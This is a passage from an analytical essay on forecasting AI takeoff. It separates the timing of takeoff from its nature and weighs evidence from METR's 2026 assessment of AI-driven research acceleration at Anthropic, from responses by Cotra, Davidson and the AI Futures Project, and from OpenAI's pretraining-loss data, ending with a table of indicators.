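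Sarma and colleagues also remark that *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. That is right if "gradual" only means without a jump, since the *AI 2027* team describes its forecast as continuous. But Sarma and colleagues also define a gradual takeoff as one that unfolds over years, in which people deploy each improvement and see its effects before the next major one. *AI 2027* is too fast to fit that definition, because its whole takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. It would also count as fast by Christiano's economic test if world output doubled within a year soon afterwards.

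Sarma and colleagues combine the cruxes into typical positions, each with its own dates. People who trust in scale expect AGI by the early 2030s and a compressed takeoff. Those who think moderately new methods will be needed expect AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s and a gradual takeoff. For those who expect AGI in the 2050s or later, the question of takeoff is "premature". "Economic skeptics" may accept fast technical progress but expect the economy to change slowly. None of these positions combines a late arrival with an abrupt takeoff, so a policymaker who planned for each of them would still not have planned for AGI in 2055 followed by superintelligence a few months later.

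*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the question differently. It separates two steps in the argument that the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of AI research being automated. First, AI has to become far better than human experts, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. Second, large numbers of these systems have to be able to build things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard those things are to build.

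Epoch AI proposes estimating how long a specified set of AI systems would need to develop a particular technology. For example, could a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, build nanotechnology within a few years? If they could, smarter systems could too. If they probably couldn't, anyone who still expects nanotechnology soon after AGI has to say what extra ability would let AI build it that quickly.

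This kind of estimate has precedents. In 1903, the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could propel a rocket into space and gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples because they succeeded. The method is useful for the dispute between the two teams of 2025 because it assumes both the date and the explosion. Kokotajlo and Narayanan could each estimate how long a billion expert AIs would need to build a particular machine, including the time for experiments, factories and permits, and compare their answers stage by stage.

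## Which observations tell timing and nature apart

Nobody can yet watch a billion expert AIs build a machine, so evidence about takeoff has to come from things people can measure now, such as how quickly AI companies improve their models. An analyst then asks how likely each measurement would be under each hypothesis.

In this example, "soon" means that AI can do all the work of AI researchers by the end of 2030, and "abrupt" means that superintelligence follows within a year of AI gaining that ability. Each of the four combinations of soon or not and abrupt or not starts with a probability of 0.25. As in the earlier table of invented evidence, an observation that depends only on the date changes the probability of "soon" and leaves "abrupt" at 0.50, while one that depends only on the kind of takeoff changes the probability of "abrupt" and leaves "soon" at 0.50.

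| The observation is four times as likely if takeoff is... | Soon | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| soon | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| abrupt | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| both soon and abrupt | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The observation in the bottom row favours one combination over the other three, so it changes both beliefs. It also links them, so that an abrupt takeoff now has a probability of 0.80 if takeoff comes soon but still 0.50 if it comes late. Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research might well be of this sort, since it suggests both that full automation is near and that progress feeds on itself.

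### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR evaluators worked inside Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic invited them as it prepared to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

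METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case some of the measured acceleration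 isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This number matters more for the nature of takeoff, because a company could double its pace for many reasons unrelated to feedback. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

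Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

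AI wasn't yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so using AI to improve AI still required people. Researchers at Anthropic did, however, describe "signs of life" of such contributions.

Anthropic had set a threshold in advance, much as Heuer and Pherson recommend. Under its July 2026 safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. The first condition is about pace and the second about feedback. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks it has already met it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's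 July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### How the AI Futures Project responded

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues moved up their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can fully automate AI research. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

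They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. You get nearly the same number by attributing 80% of the rise in AECI's growth rate to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, so Lifland and colleagues also tried several other methods.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
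|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

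At least three of the four simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation. Someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion could accept the dates they give, so to that extent the change was only about timing.

To filter the model, Lifland and colleagues kept its structure and parameter ranges but discarded the simulations in which AI wasn't speeding up progress enough by November. Because the model links an early speed-up to a fast takeoff, filtering changes beliefs about timing and nature together. But every remaining simulation contains that link, so filtering can't show whether the link is right.

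They also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This made the predicted date later, because most simulations that reached 1.7 by November had been climbing more steeply. With a second measurement, we can see how quickly AI's help is growing, which matters more for the kind of takeoff than how much AI is helping at one point in time.

A result that a model considered this unlikely is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose you had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly built, and that a better one would have given the result a 30% chance instead of 4%. The probability that the model is badly built should now be

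(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in both the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion. Until someone identifies the problem, February 2027 deserves less weight than the dates from the simple extrapolations.

Their overall forecasts also imply a view about the nature of the change. For example, someone might give the SAR a 60% chance of arriving before 2028, and AI that can automate all white-collar work a 45% chance. That person thinks that if the SAR arrives before 2028, there is a 75% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow it before 2028 too.

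### Two updates from one finding

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats timing and nature separately. Davidson updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, and moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. The explosion depends on whether AI can keep improving AI at an accelerating rate with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson divides this loop into three stages.

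The first stage is how much extra research labour a more capable AI provides. Scores had risen by about two years' worth of progress, much less than Davidson would have thought necessary for so much extra labour, so this stage now looks much stronger.

Next, the labour has to produce more research. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips, but not against the more moderate view that a chip shortage will stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. Finding some algorithms may also require training larger models. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson considers this stage only slightly stronger than before.

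Finally, the additional research has to make AI more capable. If progress sped up partly because improvements were easier to find, each unit of research improved AI more than people had assumed. So someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should think this third stage is stronger, unless hiring or the supply of chips for experiments also sped up a lot.

Davidson concludes that an explosion "could still go either way" and is less confident of one than Lifland and colleagues seem to be. This is the most convincing reading of the METR assessment, because the doubling is direct evidence that AI is getting close to automating research, but weaker evidence about what happens after that, when AI does all the research and there may be fewer chips per AI researcher.

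### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double. She works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

AI capability grows partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because they find better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to supply all of the extra growth. To double total growth, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before if they used to provide half of it, or 2.5 times as much if they used to provide two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this multiple.

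Finding algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that

pace of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so sustaining the new pace for months takes still more labour, which Cotra roughly estimates at ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI was speeding them up by a similar amount, about twelvefold, but Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic.

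Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so that people think, read and talk ten times faster. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, and hiring could probably never have achieved such a speed-up.

By this estimate, Anthropic has passed a threshold that an outside researcher set in the spring. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the researcher promised to shorten their timelines radically if AI was as useful as having employees work four times as fast, but thought this very unlikely at the time. The threshold was a good indicator of timing, but it wasn't meant to show what kind of takeoff would follow.

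Cotra then extrapolates that if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research even more, the naive result is superintelligence within a year. The disagreement about nature is entirely about whether the acceleration compounds. A reader who thinks the speed-up will level off can accept the tenfold figure and still reject the date.

Cotra's arithmetic also gives some support to that reader. If ten times the labour only doubles progress, much of the extra labour goes into harder problems or waiting for experiments. Doubling the pace of discovery again would take at least another fourfold increase in labour. AI may well provide that, particularly if companies can run many more copies, but the amount of labour required grows quickly.

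### Whether it is the same speed-up twice

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic has only had the speed-up that OpenAI had earlier. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding them for good results. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates the acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024.

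Almost all of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up that year, but they too began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. If large-scale RL caused both speed-ups, the second is no better evidence of an intelligence explosion than the first.

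METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation, since OpenAI's speed-up is already part of the earlier trend. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 fits it too. METR claims that AI is now the main reason the pace has stayed high, but its reasons are among the parts that Anthropic redacted. More data could show whether the cause is a better training method, which should make scores rise along a steeper straight line, or a strong feedback loop, which should make the line keep getting steeper.

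*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) instead redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's family of larger models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The fit is good, but the data are noisy enough to fit several explanations. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently, which would mean that it is still accelerating. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring as a major cause. Another favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

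In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a step at Mythos and no other change. That view is much harder to maintain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. How far a finding should move someone also depends on how much of it they already believed. METR's result didn't surprise Mowshowitz, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and Mowshowitz still puts the SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

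The cause of the acceleration matters even more. The table uses invented probabilities for METR's result under each hypothesis, and each hypothesis again starts at 25%.

| Cause of the acceleration | Soon, abrupt | Soon, gradual | Late, abrupt | Late, gradual | New chance of "soon" | New chance of "abrupt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 77% | 62% |
| A better training method | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% | 50% |

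If AI is the main cause, the result is good evidence about timing and moderate evidence about nature, as Davidson thinks. If the cause is a better training method, the result is weak evidence about timing and no evidence about nature. Two people who accept every number METR published can therefore reach quite different conclusions about takeoff.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures since 2024, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's estimate has the same limit. If AI improves quickly at well-specified tasks but slowly at choosing which research to do, full automation could still be some way off.

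### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In late November, OpenAI released a measure that leaves out RL. Developers first train a language model to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, and the overall loss is the average across tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.70 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%.

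Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress on this sort of prediction as the key to understanding advances in AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

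Nine months at the new rate equals 5.3 years at the old one, which puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its previous trend. That is less than half of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity.

The old trend may also have been unusually slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the results of ordinary human work had accumulated and then appeared together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The average improvement since 2022, including nine months at the new rate, is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. The recent pace is three or four times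 that average, which is still fast, but much less than seven times.

Measurement problems could explain some of the rest. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it built GPT-4o. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that splitting text into more tokens makes each one easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look better than OpenAI's in a naive comparison. If GPT-4o's tokens were longer and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat.

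Loss also doesn't follow capability closely. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to RL. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and explained that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage.

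In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, and OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while ECI and a similar index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers. A forecaster who follows loss and one who follows ECI would disagree about whether progress broke from its trend this year.

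The loss record is therefore modest evidence that takeoff will come soon, since OpenAI's models are improving quickly whatever the reason. It is little evidence about what kind of change takeoff will be until someone knows how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from the backlog. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

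### Indicators for the next few years

To show what kind of change is happening, an indicator has to distinguish feedback from ordinary causes of progress, such as more chips and staff, so it should specify what happens to both. Much of this information is private, so outsiders will need either published data or more assessments like METR's, preferably with fewer redactions. The thresholds below are rough judgements.

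| Indicator | Favours | Reading that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, a leading company lets AI choose its experiments and loses no speed | Soon | People still choose most of the experiments |
| AI also improves faster at work that is hard to check | Soon | Only programming, mathematics and similar work speeds up |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss falls by at least 0.15 in 2027 on the same test | Soon | The fall slows to about 0.05 a year once the backlog is used up |
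| AECI growth goes from two to four times its old rate within a year, while chips and staff grow as before | Abrupt, through feedback | Scores keep rising in a straight line at about twice the old rate |
| A new model scores at least ten years above the earlier trend | Abrupt, through a jump | New models stay within a year or two of the trend |
| World economic growth rises far above normal for several years before AI can do all AI research | Gradual | Growth is still normal when AI reaches that point |
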